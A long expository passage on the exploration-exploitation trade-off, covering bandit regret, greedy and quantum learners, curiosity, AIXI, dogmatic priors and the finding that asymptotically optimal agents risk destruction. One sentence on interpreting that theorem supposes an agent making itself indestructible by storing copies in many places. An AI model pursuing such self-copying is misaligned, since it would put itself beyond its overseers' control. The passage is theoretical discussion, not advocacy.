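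The learner still makes mistakes, because B is sometimes ahead by luck. If the arms pay out independently, A's lead over B grows by one in 30 per cent of rounds, shrinks by one in 20 per cent, and stays the same in the rest. On average, A's lead is below zero for 20 rounds and at zero for 10, when the learner has to guess. The learner therefore pulls B about 25 times, however long it plays, and loses 2.5 coins. With ordinary feedback, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a loss of about 45 coins over 10,000 rounds, and the loss keeps growing with further play.

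With rates of 51 and 50 per cent, the same calculation gives 2,500 wrong pulls and a loss of 25 coins. None of those pulls was exploration, because the learner always chose the arm that looked best. Regret measures everything a learner loses through ignorance. Only part of that loss comes from giving up reward to gain information, and under full feedback that part is zero.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, trace the exploration-exploitation trade-off to missing feedback about the options the decision-maker didn't choose. A doctor who gives a patient one drug doesn't learn how the patient would have done on another. A small investor has something close to full feedback, because she can follow the price of shares she doesn't own.

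### Greedy learners whose circumstances vary

The doctor may still learn about both drugs without ever experimenting if her patients differ enough. Bastani and colleagues prove this for the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some facts about the situation before each choice. These facts, called the context, are written as a list of numbers $X$. For the doctor, they might be a patient's age and blood pressure. Each arm $i$ has a list of unknown weights $\beta_i$, and its expected reward is $X^\top\beta_i$. A greedy learner estimates the weights by ordinary regression and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward.

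With two arms, the greedy learner in effect cuts the possible contexts in two with a flat boundary through the origin. It uses one arm on one side and the other arm on the other. The condition that Bastani and colleagues call covariate diversity is that there is a positive number $\lambda_0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\bigr]\Bigr)\;\ge\;\lambda_0$$

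Here $u$ sets the direction of the cut, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ keeps only the contexts on one side of it, and $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue, measures how much those contexts vary in the direction where they vary least. Wherever the cut falls, then, both sides contain a fair share of contexts that vary in every direction, so both arms keep receiving varied cases even while the learner's estimates are badly wrong.

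In the simplest example, patients come in two equally common types, coded +1 and −1, and each drug's effect is a weight times the code. A drug that looks better for one type must look worse for the other, so a greedy doctor gives each drug to about half her patients, whatever she believes. Here $\lambda_0$ is one half.

Under this condition and two more standard ones, the greedy learner's regret with two arms grows no faster than $\ln T$. Goldenshluger and Zeevi had already proved that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly in this problem. The greedy learner still incurs this unavoidable regret, but it never has to choose an arm that looks worse. The guarantee weakens quickly as the contexts become more alike, because the greedy learner's regret bound is proportional to $1/\lambda_0^2$.

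Covariate diversity is a demanding condition. It fails if a drug can have a baseline effect that is the same for everyone, because the model represents that effect by adding a 1 to every context, so some cut puts all the patients on one side. The ordinary slot machine is the extreme case, since its context is always 1. Without diversity, or with more than two arms, Bastani and colleagues can prove only that the greedy learner succeeds with some probability, because it may drop a good arm early and never return to it. Their guarantee improves with less noise, fewer arms and more initial samples of each arm.

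Variation can also help the short-sighted seller who got stuck at a price of 1. Bastani and colleagues cite work on pricing in which changes in demand over time let a greedy seller learn without experimenting.

A learner usually can't tell in advance whether its contexts vary enough, so the Greedy-First algorithm, also by Bastani and colleagues, starts out greedy and checks its data. After the first $t_0$ rounds, it calculates for each arm the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of $xx^\top$ over the contexts $x$ in which it has pulled that arm. This eigenvalue is low if the learner has rarely tried the arm, or has tried it only in similar contexts. If it falls below $\lambda_0 t/4$ in round $t$ for any arm, the algorithm switches permanently to a standard method that forces some exploration. Its regret is of order $\ln T$ whether or not the contexts are diverse.

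With two arms and diverse contexts, the probability that Greedy-First ever switches is at most

$$\delta=\frac{2d}{C_1}\,e^{-C_1t_0},\qquad C_1=\frac{\lambda_0}{40\,x_{\max}^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a context and $x_{\max}$ is the greatest length a context can have. For the two types of patient, $C_1$ is 1/80, so the doctor needs an initial period of about 774 patients to be 99 per cent sure of never having to experiment.

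If one arm is worse in every context, Greedy-First always switches to deliberate exploration eventually. A learner with low regret must pull that arm less and less often, so data on it accumulate too slowly to meet a threshold that rises every round. This is the situation with an ordinary slot machine, where deliberate exploration is necessary.

Raghavan and colleagues get a similar result, but the only variation they need is a small random jitter in the contexts. One arm can be best in every round, whereas Bastani and colleagues need each of the two arms to be the better one in a good share of contexts. Raghavan and colleagues' model is also easier in another respect, because all arms share one list of unknown weights, so a reward from one arm gives information about the others. Their method, called smoothed analysis, comes from Spielman and Teng's work on the simplex algorithm, which is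 very slow on some contrived problems but fast on slightly altered versions of them.

In this model, a greedy learner that updates its estimates in small batches does almost as well as the best possible algorithm on the same problem. Its regret, averaged over its prior beliefs, is larger by at most a factor that grows like a power of $\ln T$. The proof shows that the jitter makes the greedy learner's data rich enough to reconstruct a run of any other algorithm, slowed by some factor $Y$. After $t$ rounds, the greedy learner therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after $t/Y$ rounds, so its choice is at least as good.

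Jitter doesn't eliminate regret. If both arms receive the same jitter, there are problems on which every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If each arm has its own independent jitter and the number of arms is small, regret is at most of order $T^{1/3}$. Over a million rounds, these rates give 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Some evidence suggests that real data are often varied enough. Bastani and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues tested many bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets, and that the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of others on more than 400. But some other method did better on over a hundred datasets, and it may be unclear which kind a learner has.

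### Practising in a simulator

A simulator lets a learner explore without using up real rounds. If a learner has an exact simulator of the machine whose arms pay out 60 and 50 per cent of the time, it can pull each arm 921 times in simulation and then play the one with the higher average. By a standard inequality, the chance of picking the wrong arm is at most one in 10,000. The wrong arm would earn about 1,000 fewer coins over 10,000 real rounds, so the expected loss is at most a tenth of a coin.

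The learner used computing time instead of coins to get its information. It needed 1,842 simulated pulls here, and would need a hundred times as many if the gap between the arms were 0.01. Buchholz, Kübler and Schölkopf (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits and Quantum Channel Oracles*, give the general rule that the number of pulls needed to find the best arm grows with the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the inferior arms, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap of arm $i$. Telling the learner all the payment rates, but not which arm has which, reduces this number by at most a constant or logarithmic factor.

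A learner that controls the simulator's random numbers can also replay a winning draw. Buchholz and colleagues point out that regret is then no longer a sensible measure, because the learner could repeat one lucky pull for ever. The exploration trade-off arises only when the learner can't control the random outcomes of its actions.

The simulator must also be accurate. If an error gives arm B a 65 per cent reward rate in simulation, the learner will choose B, and more simulated pulls will only make it more confident. In chess the rules are known, so a program can build an exact simulator without observing anything. For patients or berry patches, somebody has to collect real observations first, which may mean giving up some reward.

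### Copies that share what they learn

Programs can be copied, and the copies can pool their results. Suppose that $M$ copies each play $T$ rounds on machines with the same payment rates. Within each round they take turns, and every copy sees each result at once. Together they are in exactly the position of one learner with $MT$ rounds. For a single learner with $T$ rounds, the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, so for the group

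$$\text{total regret}\approx\sqrt{KMT},\qquad \text{regret per copy}\approx\frac{\sqrt{KMT}}{M}=\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{\sqrt{M}}$$

When $M$ copies of a learner share information, the regret per copy falls by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, while the total rises by the same factor. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, a single learner has a regret of 141. A hundred copies that share information have a regret of 14 each, or 1,414 in total. If they never communicate, their total regret could be ten times as high, about 14,140.

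Copies that choose simultaneously instead of in turn still can't go below this lower bound. A single learner with $MT$ rounds could imitate them by ignoring its latest results, so any limit on the single learner also applies to the group.

The hardest machine for the group has a smaller gap between its arms than the hardest machine for a copy on its own. Over 10,000 rounds, a gap of about 0.014 is hardest for one learner. A hundred copies detect that gap easily, and the gap that is hardest for them is ten times smaller.

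Sharing saves more on a machine with a fixed and noticeable gap. For payment rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a loss of $4.9\ln(MT)$ for the whole group. A hundred copies would lose about 68 coins in total, or two thirds of a coin each, while one copy alone would lose about 45. These figures are rough because the formula describes the long run, but they show how little each member of a large group can lose by exploring when all the members want the same thing.

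The copies must face the same arms, though. Birds in different valleys learn little from each other about their own berries. If reports are delayed, a copy may try an arm that another has already found to be bad.

### Rivals who wait or compete

Individuals who see each other's results but care only about their own rewards have a reason to let someone else explore. Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation.

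Two agents with γ = 0.9 face the safe arm and the untried arm from the discounting example. The safe arm yields 0.8 per round. The untried arm has a 20 per cent chance of yielding 1 in every round and otherwise always yields nothing, and one pull by either agent reveals its value to both. An agent that always pulls the safe arm has a discounted total of 8. If it tries the untried arm first, its expected total is 7.76, while the other agent, who only watches, can expect 8.36. The pair's expected total is therefore 16.12 if one of them explores, compared with 16 if neither does, but neither will explore because doing so lowers its own expected total.

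At a safe payment of 0.7, a lone agent would be barely willing to explore, for a total of 7.04. With two agents, one that lets the other explore first gets a total of 7.54, so each would rather wait. Two copies of an agent with a common goal would not have this problem, since they would not care which of them explored first.

Raghavan and colleagues describe users of recommendation systems in similar terms. Each user sees what earlier users chose and the results, then picks whatever looks best, as the greedy algorithm does. Users are reluctant to follow a recommendation that benefits only later users.

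Rivals can also explore too much when they compete for the reward itself. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, two foragers that split rewards start at one end of a row of sites, where the reward is 1 per step. They don't know that the far end, $d$ steps away, has a reward of $R$. In the basic version, neither learns anything from the other, so neither can free-ride on the other's information.

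If one forager stays at the near site, the other gets only half a unit per step there but would have the far reward to itself. It faces the same problem as a lone forager with $R$ doubled, so competition gives it a stronger reason to leave. But if its rival explores effectively, the two would often have to share the far reward, and staying can become the better response.

With $R$ = 2.1 and $d$ = 4, the best stable outcome for the pair is that one explores and the other stays. But when the foragers adjust their exploration rates in small steps, 83 per cent of starting points lead to both exploring. The pair then collects only 84 per cent of what it would in the best stable outcome. If the far reward is more distant or less valuable, both may stay even though the pair would do better if one left.

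In another version of the model, a forager that finds the far reward signals the other, which can then change its exploration rate. This removes many of the cases of excessive exploration and can produce a stable outcome with a higher total than any outcome without the signal. Sharing information can therefore help even rivals who split the reward.

### Rewards held in a quantum state

An ordinary pull gives the learner one random reward. In the model introduced by Wan and colleagues, a pull instead lets the learner run a reversible quantum operation once, forwards or backwards. The operation, called a quantum reward oracle, prepares the state

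$$|0\rangle\;\to\;\sum_{\omega}\sqrt{P(\omega)}\;|\omega\rangle\,|y(\omega)\rangle$$

This combines every possible outcome $\omega$ and its reward $y(\omega)$ in one state, with each pair weighted by the square root of the outcome's probability. If the learner measures the state immediately, it gets one random reward, as it would from an ordinary arm. The advantage comes from running the operation many times before measuring.

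Chen and Cai (2026), in *Towards Noise-Resilient Quantum Multi-Armed and Stochastic Linear Bandits*, set out the formula for a win-or-lose arm. Write its average reward as $\sin^2\theta$. After $m$ amplification steps, which use the oracle and its inverse, the chance of measuring a win is

$$\sin^2\bigl((2m+1)\,\theta\bigr)$$

A small difference in θ between two arms thus becomes $2m+1$ times as large. A single ordinary pull barely distinguishes an arm that wins 50 per cent of the time from one that wins 51 per cent. After 50 amplification steps, a measurement gives a win 50 per cent of the time for the first arm and 95 per cent for the second. This measurement uses the oracle 101 times, whereas ordinary sampling takes on the order of 10,000 pulls to tell the arms apart. In general, estimating an average to accuracy ε takes about $1/\varepsilon$ quantum queries instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$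 samples.

That difference removes the square root from the worst-case regret. An ordinary learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls and loses ε on each, so it loses about $1/\varepsilon$ in total. This total grows as the gap ε shrinks, until the learner runs out of rounds. A quantum learner needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ pulls, so its total loss is about the same for every gap, apart from a logarithmic factor that comes from having to be very sure.

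The algorithm by Wan and colleagues has to work in stages, because the learner sees nothing until it measures, and measuring destroys the state. In each stage, it plays only the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Each time it returns to an arm, it doubles the length of the stage and halves the margin of error. Its regret is at most of order $K\ln T$.

Liu and colleagues proved in August 2026 that the worst-case regret is of order $K\ln(1+T/K)$ and that no quantum algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With two arms and a million rounds, the orders of growth compare as follows, ignoring constants.

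| Learner | Order of worst-case regret | K = 2, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary learner | $\sqrt{KT}$ | 1,414 |
| Each of 100 ordinary copies that share | $\sqrt{KT/M}$ | 141 |
| One learner with quantum reward oracles | $K\ln(1+T/K)$ | 26 |

The lower bound needed a new proof. The classical argument compares two machines that differ in one arm, but a quantum learner can tell two fixed, known possibilities apart with a limited number of queries, however sure it needs to be. Liu and colleagues therefore compare one machine with a range of alternatives in which the neglected arm is better by an unknown amount. A test that must be reliable across the whole range needs more queries as the permitted error shrinks. Their result rules out regret that stops growing, a possibility Wan and colleagues had left open, so exploration in this model still adds to regret, though much less than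 in the classical one.

All this requires the reward to be a quantum process that the learner can run forwards and backwards. An environment simulated on a quantum computer provides one directly, as Wan and colleagues note, but a patient, a berry patch or a customer does not. According to Buchholz and colleagues, copying past results into a quantum memory would not help either, because most of the effort goes into collecting the results, and averaging them on an ordinary computer would take less work than storing them.

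Buchholz and colleagues also prove that the speed-up in finding the best arm disappears if the learner can't control the randomness behind the rewards, even if it can query many arms in superposition, which Wan and colleagues don't allow. If each query has a fresh random outcome, a quantum learner needs at least the same order of queries as an ordinary one. They add that regret in its usual sense fits only this case. In the model by Wan and colleagues, each use of an arm's oracle adds that arm's gap to the regret, although the learner receives no usable reward.

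Hardware noise is a further problem. Wan and colleagues simulated their algorithm for 100,000 rounds on two arms with average rewards of 0.4 and 0.5, using error rates up to and above those of the Sycamore quantum processor. At Sycamore's level, regret varied more from run to run, but its average hardly changed. Even without noise, the quantum algorithm did no better than the ordinary UCB rule in this test, because 100,000 rounds were too few to make up for its large constant factors. In noiseless simulations of a million rounds, it had much lower regret than UCB when the gap between the arms' average rewards was small. With a gap of 0.002, UCB still hadn't distinguished the arms by the end.

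Chen and Cai are less optimistic about noise, and warn that it can bias the estimates and may eliminate the speed-up. Unlike random scatter, a bias doesn't average out with more queries, and one larger than the gap could make the wrong arm look best. They propose an estimator that models the noise and sets the number of amplification steps accordingly. In their simulations it gave more accurate estimates and lower regret under several kinds of noise, but the practical advantage has yet to be shown on a real device.

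### Making information a goal of its own

One proposal changes the learner's goals rather than its situation. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that the dilemma arises only if exploration and exploitation both serve the same objective, reward, and the outcome of an action is uncertain beforehand. They suggest that animals explore out of curiosity, with information as a second goal as important as reward.

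In this theory, an observation's information value depends on how much it changes the agent's memory. If $E_t$ is the information value and $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, the agent maximises the expected sum of $\max[E_t,R_t]$. Under the proposed rule, the agent seeks information when it is worth more than the reward on offer, and otherwise seeks reward. A boredom threshold stops the agent from studying things once it can learn almost nothing more from them. The practical version of the rule compares only the last reward with the last gain in information.

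This applies to the bird that can stay with a patch worth 6 or cross to one that yields 9 or 1. If it values what it would learn by crossing at 8, it should cross, since 8 is more than 6, and by its own standard it gives up nothing. It should cross even on its last visit, when it can no longer use what it learns, although it then gets 5 units of food on average instead of 6. The bird avoids the dilemma because it is no longer trying to get as much food as possible, but a bird that wants only food still faces it.

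The proposal also needs a common scale for food and information so that the agent can compare them. Peterson and Verstynen assume that the two are equally important for survival, and label this a conjecture. If natural selection set the scale, it presumably did so according to how often information later led to food, so the original trade-off would reappear at the level of evolution.

The theory may be right about how animals behave. Peterson and Verstynen cite studies in which animals prefer satisfying their curiosity to an external reward, even when they must give something up to get the information. Their simulations also suggest that curiosity is a good way to collect reward. It matched or beat other exploration strategies on several bandit tasks, although the gains were small on all but one. Its advantage was clearer when the agents' settings were poorly tuned.

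Those comparisons measured total reward, and a curious agent loses some reward whenever it studies an inferior arm. If its rule does well in the long run on every machine, the Lai–Robbins bound applies to the agent too, whatever its reason for pulling an arm.

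## Theory of agents with unlimited computing power

With enough computing power, a program could play perfect chess without ever trying a bad move, because the rules determine where every move leads. Perhaps learners explore only because their computing power is limited. Computer scientists have tested this idea mathematically by defining agents with unlimited computing power and proving how they would behave.

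### AIXI

The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every world that a computer program could simulate as possible. A world here is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any series of actions. Simpler worlds get more weight, and the measure of simplicity is $K(\nu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes world $\nu$. The weighted worlds add up to a mixture, ξ:

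$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

This is the weight AIXI gives to seeing the observations and rewards $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if it takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. A world whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so worlds that fit its observations poorly lose weight. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture, allowing for everything it might learn later and how it would then act. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds with these weights.

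Someone still has to choose AIXI's discount function, because extra computing power would not determine the right discount factor, γ. Genewein and colleagues note that, for tasks with no fixed end, there is no uniquely best way to weigh earlier rewards against later ones.

The exploration problem has a solution for AIXI, because exploring is part of its plan. Unlike the curious agents of Peterson and Verstynen, it values information only for the reward it will bring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with far fewer possible worlds. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A risky action gives no reward until some unknown step, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the risky action never giving a reward, and one quarter to its giving one from the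 start. The remaining quarter is spread over later starting steps, with later ones less likely.

With γ = 0.9, always taking the safe action is worth 0.5, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. Trying the risky action once at the start, and returning to the safe one after a failure, is worth

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875$$

A perfect planner therefore explores, even though three times out of four it gets nothing on the first step when it could have had 0.5. In a bandit problem, the Gittins index gives the answer to the same kind of calculation. The agent can calculate the correct choice between exploring and exploiting, but it still gives up reward for information.

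The same agent can also be right to stop. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never makes one. If the action starts paying at step 150, the agent loses half a unit at every step from then on, even though its reasoning was correct.

### Priors that prevent exploration

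AIXI's weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. For an agent that only makes predictions, this hardly matters, because changing the language changes the limit on its total errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their proof starts from any computable policy π, such as "always pull arm B". It then defines a world ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward is 0 for ever. The new mixture is

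$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a legitimate universal prior, because every computable world keeps some weight.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so nothing it sees can change its relative belief in them. Its probability for ν stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from π yields nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, it is 99 per cent sure that any departure would yield nothing. It can go on pulling arm B for ever, even if B gives a reward 2 per cent of the time and arm A does so 60 per cent of the time.

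Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task where the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment doesn't affect its choice. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a time-bounded variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

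These priors seem absurd, since this one puts half its weight on a world designed to punish disobedience. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs in the ordinary language be easy to run in the strange one doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior, because with ε = 0.01 they need only seven extra bits.

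AIXI can explore too little even when its prior wasn't built to make it fail. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it stops exploring in some worlds and so never learns to act well there. Leike and Hutter attribute this to discounting, because an agent that discounts must start exploiting before it has learned enough to correct the biases in its prior. The agent learns to predict the results of its own actions accurately, but it may remain wrong about actions it doesn't take. They mention, as an exception, that a Bayes-optimal agent does learn to act as well as possible if its horizon grows without limit and its possible worlds are all Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent.

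The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of a real problem. A Bayesian agent can ignore a better option for ever and still be optimal under its own prior.

### Agents that are sure to learn

Researchers have therefore looked for agents that eventually do well in whichever world they are in. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give two definitions. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(t)$ be the value of policy π from step $t$ onwards in world μ, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $V^{*}_{\mu}(t)$ be the best value available from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world of the class,

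$$V^{*}_{\mu}(t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(t)\to 0$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap disappears:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[V^{*}_{\mu}(t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(t)\bigr]\to 0$$

A weakly optimal agent can go on making bad mistakes for ever, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its time.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent can be strongly optimal in all deterministic computable worlds, at least when the discount function is computable. Like the Lai–Robbins bound, the proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent. In the first world, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The second world is the same, except that a long enough run of "down" after that point makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, a run of three is long enough. The agent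 never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both worlds. In the second world it gets at most 0.5, although it could have got at least 0.75.

The proof applies only to agents whose history fully determines their next action. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that an agent that randomises can succeed. An agent that explores on a fixed schedule loses substantial value whenever a long exploratory run is due. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, its expected loss shrinks towards zero, but it still explores infinitely often. The paper's agent, Inq, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls to zero.

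Inq's guarantee requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent doesn't look further and further ahead as it gets older. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the horizon keeps growing, where step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$. At step $t$, half of the remaining weight falls on the next $t$ steps, so the agent looks about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000 and about a million ahead at step one million. Each weight is attached to a fixed step rather than to a delay from the present, and the weights are time-consistent by the test in Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011).

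For this agent, finding a hidden reward may require an experiment as long as its whole life so far. If it keeps running such experiments, its average value stays below the best possible in worlds with nothing to find, but if it stops, it misses the reward in worlds that have one. So no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal under this discount function, whether or not a computer could run it.

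With a constant discount factor γ, the horizon stays fixed and a weakly optimal agent exists. At step $t$, it starts a burst of about $\ln t$ random actions with probability $1/t$. Otherwise, it finds the first world on a fixed list that is consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that world. The bursts last about 14 steps by step one million and eventually outlast any fixed horizon, but the share of the agent's time they take up shrinks toward zero.

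In the bandit examples, a higher γ made an agent less likely to settle on the worse arm, whereas here a horizon that keeps growing makes long-run success impossible for a deterministic agent. A patient agent can gain more from information, but it also needs to learn more when its world could be any computable one.

Exploration also lowers reward in a more recent agent, AIQI, which Kim and Lee (2026) describe in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI has no model of the world and directly predicts its future reward from each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a constant rate. Kim and Lee prove that its value eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best possible. For a distance of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the proof requires exploration on at most one step in a thousand. The guarantee relies on AIQI never ceasing to explore, which causes a small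 permanent loss.

Eventually optimal behaviour is easier to guarantee when fewer worlds are possible. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves such a guarantee for finite and compact classes of worlds, using agents that act on the most favourable possibility they haven't ruled out.

### Curiosity and survival

An agent that is sure to learn in every computable world has to take every possibility seriously, including that something harmful will one day turn out well. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that such an agent will almost certainly end up destroyed or "incapacitated".

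A strongly optimal agent must try every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Suppose it tried one course of action 50 times and never again, although it kept having the chance. There is a computable world that matches the real one except that the 51st attempt leads to the highest possible reward for ever. The agent would behave the same way there and never find that reward, so it wouldn't be strongly optimal.

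Some of those courses of action may be dangerous. If each attempt has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. With unlimited attempts, the chance of survival falls to zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would be able to do itself fatal harm until it had lost much of its ability to act. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

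The general proof assumes that the real world offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Without this assumption, an agent that had found near-perfect rewards could safely stop exploring. However, the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review, including Inq, try everything even when the assumption fails.

"Incapacitated" is an interpretation of the theorem, which establishes only that any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. An agent that had made itself indestructible, perhaps by storing copies in many places, would also satisfy the second condition, though few people would call it incapacitated. The theorem is more worrying for agents that can't protect themselves in this way, including every animal.

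Asymptotic optimality is also a flawed goal, because both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter think this is unavoidable when a learner can make irreversible mistakes. Much research on reinforcement learning excludes such mistakes by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

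One co-author of the 2020 paper wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out. AIXI might make the same choice, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

An agent with a sensible fear of cliffs and an agent with a dogmatic prior both expect disaster if they depart from their usual behaviour, so neither collects the evidence that could prove it wrong. More computing power wouldn't help either agent tell whether its fear was justified. An agent can be sure of learning the truth only if it takes the risk, so it may have to stay ignorant to be sure of surviving.

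Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise called Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of deferring falls to zero over time. If its horizon is bounded, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy in every world, and it depends on a mentor who already knows what to avoid.

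### From ideal agents to physical ones

Unlimited computing power removes planning errors. AIXI never overlooks a consequence of its beliefs, and it calculates exactly how much an experiment is worth to it. But it still does not know which world it is in, because two worlds can agree on everything it has seen and differ only in what an untried action would do. No amount of computation can distinguish them. Genewein and colleagues therefore list incomplete knowledge among the limits on even a superintelligent machine.

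If a perfect reasoner has to give up reward for information, then a weaker physical agent must also face some trade-off between the two, as long as it has no source of information that requires giving up less reward. This is because the argument from two worlds that look alike applies to any policy.

The stronger results don't carry over so easily. They concern agents that must be ready for every computable world, unlike the bird with an inherited taste for red berries. They also describe what happens in unlimited time. The theorem about destruction doesn't specify when the destruction happens, so an agent with a short life might run very little risk from exploring.

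Another of Lattimore and Hutter's proofs does cover agents that a computer could run, provided they don't randomise. For any such agent, there is a computable world that runs a copy of the agent's program and rewards only the action the agent doesn't choose. Therefore, none of these agents is even weakly optimal in every computable world. But the world in the proof is about as complex as the agent and is designed to defeat it. Lattimore and Hutter think such worlds are unusual, though they add that a world containing another learning agent could be an exception.

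AIXI is uncomputable, so no physical device could run it exactly, although some algorithms approximate it. It considers only computable worlds, so none of them contains AIXI, and it can't represent itself as a physical part of its surroundings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that can, and the study of bounded and embedded agents starts from the same difficulty. In the original theory, planning takes no time or energy. A bird uses both when it decides where to feed, so it has to limit how much it thinks as well as how much it explores.

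## Axioms that do and do not require discounting

Even AIXI needs someone to choose its discount function. Economists and computer scientists have looked for a principled choice by proposing axioms, which are conditions that sensible preferences should meet, and working out which kinds of discounting these allow.

The result is a theorem of the form "if preferences obey these conditions, they have this form". Suppose a diner can compare any two dishes on a menu, and her preferences never go round in a circle. Then we can number the dishes so that she always prefers the one with the higher number. She needn't have any numbers in her head, and the theorem doesn't show that real diners meet the conditions. But if no numbering fits her choices, she breaks at least one of them. To prove that every optimiser discounts, someone would need axioms that force γ below 1 and a reason why every optimiser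 has to obey them.

### Koopmans's postulates

The best-known axioms come from Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. They concern preferences over programs, which are endless lists of what an agent consumes in each period. There are five:

- Continuity: a slight change to a program changes its value only slightly.
- Sensitivity: a change to the first period alone can make a program better or worse.
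- No complementarity between periods: the ranking of first-period options doesn't depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later options doesn't depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two programs start with the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their ranking unchanged.
- There is a best program and a worst one.

Stationarity is the most debatable of these. Fonseca's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow. Under stationarity, that person must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two apples in 31 days.

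Impatience is not on the list. Koopmans derived it from the postulates, at least for certain broad classes of programs. The reason is easiest to see when the value of a program has the form

$$V(x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=u(x_1)+\gamma\,V(x_2,x_3,\dots)$$

where $u(x_1)$ is the value of what the agent consumes in the first period. Because of stationarity, the agent ranks what follows the first period by the same function $V$ that it uses for whole programs, multiplied by some γ.

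The best program has the best consumption in every period, and the worst has the worst in every period. Let Δ be the difference in value between the best and worst consumption in a single period, and $D$ the difference between the best and worst programs. Then $D=\Delta+\gamma D$, so

$$\gamma=1-\frac{\Delta}{D}$$

Sensitivity makes Δ, the gap for a single period, greater than zero. The existence of a best and a worst program makes $D$, the gap between the best and worst futures, finite, so γ must be less than 1. If $D$ is ten times Δ, γ is 0.9. The agent discounts because it gives an endless future a finite value while still caring about each period.

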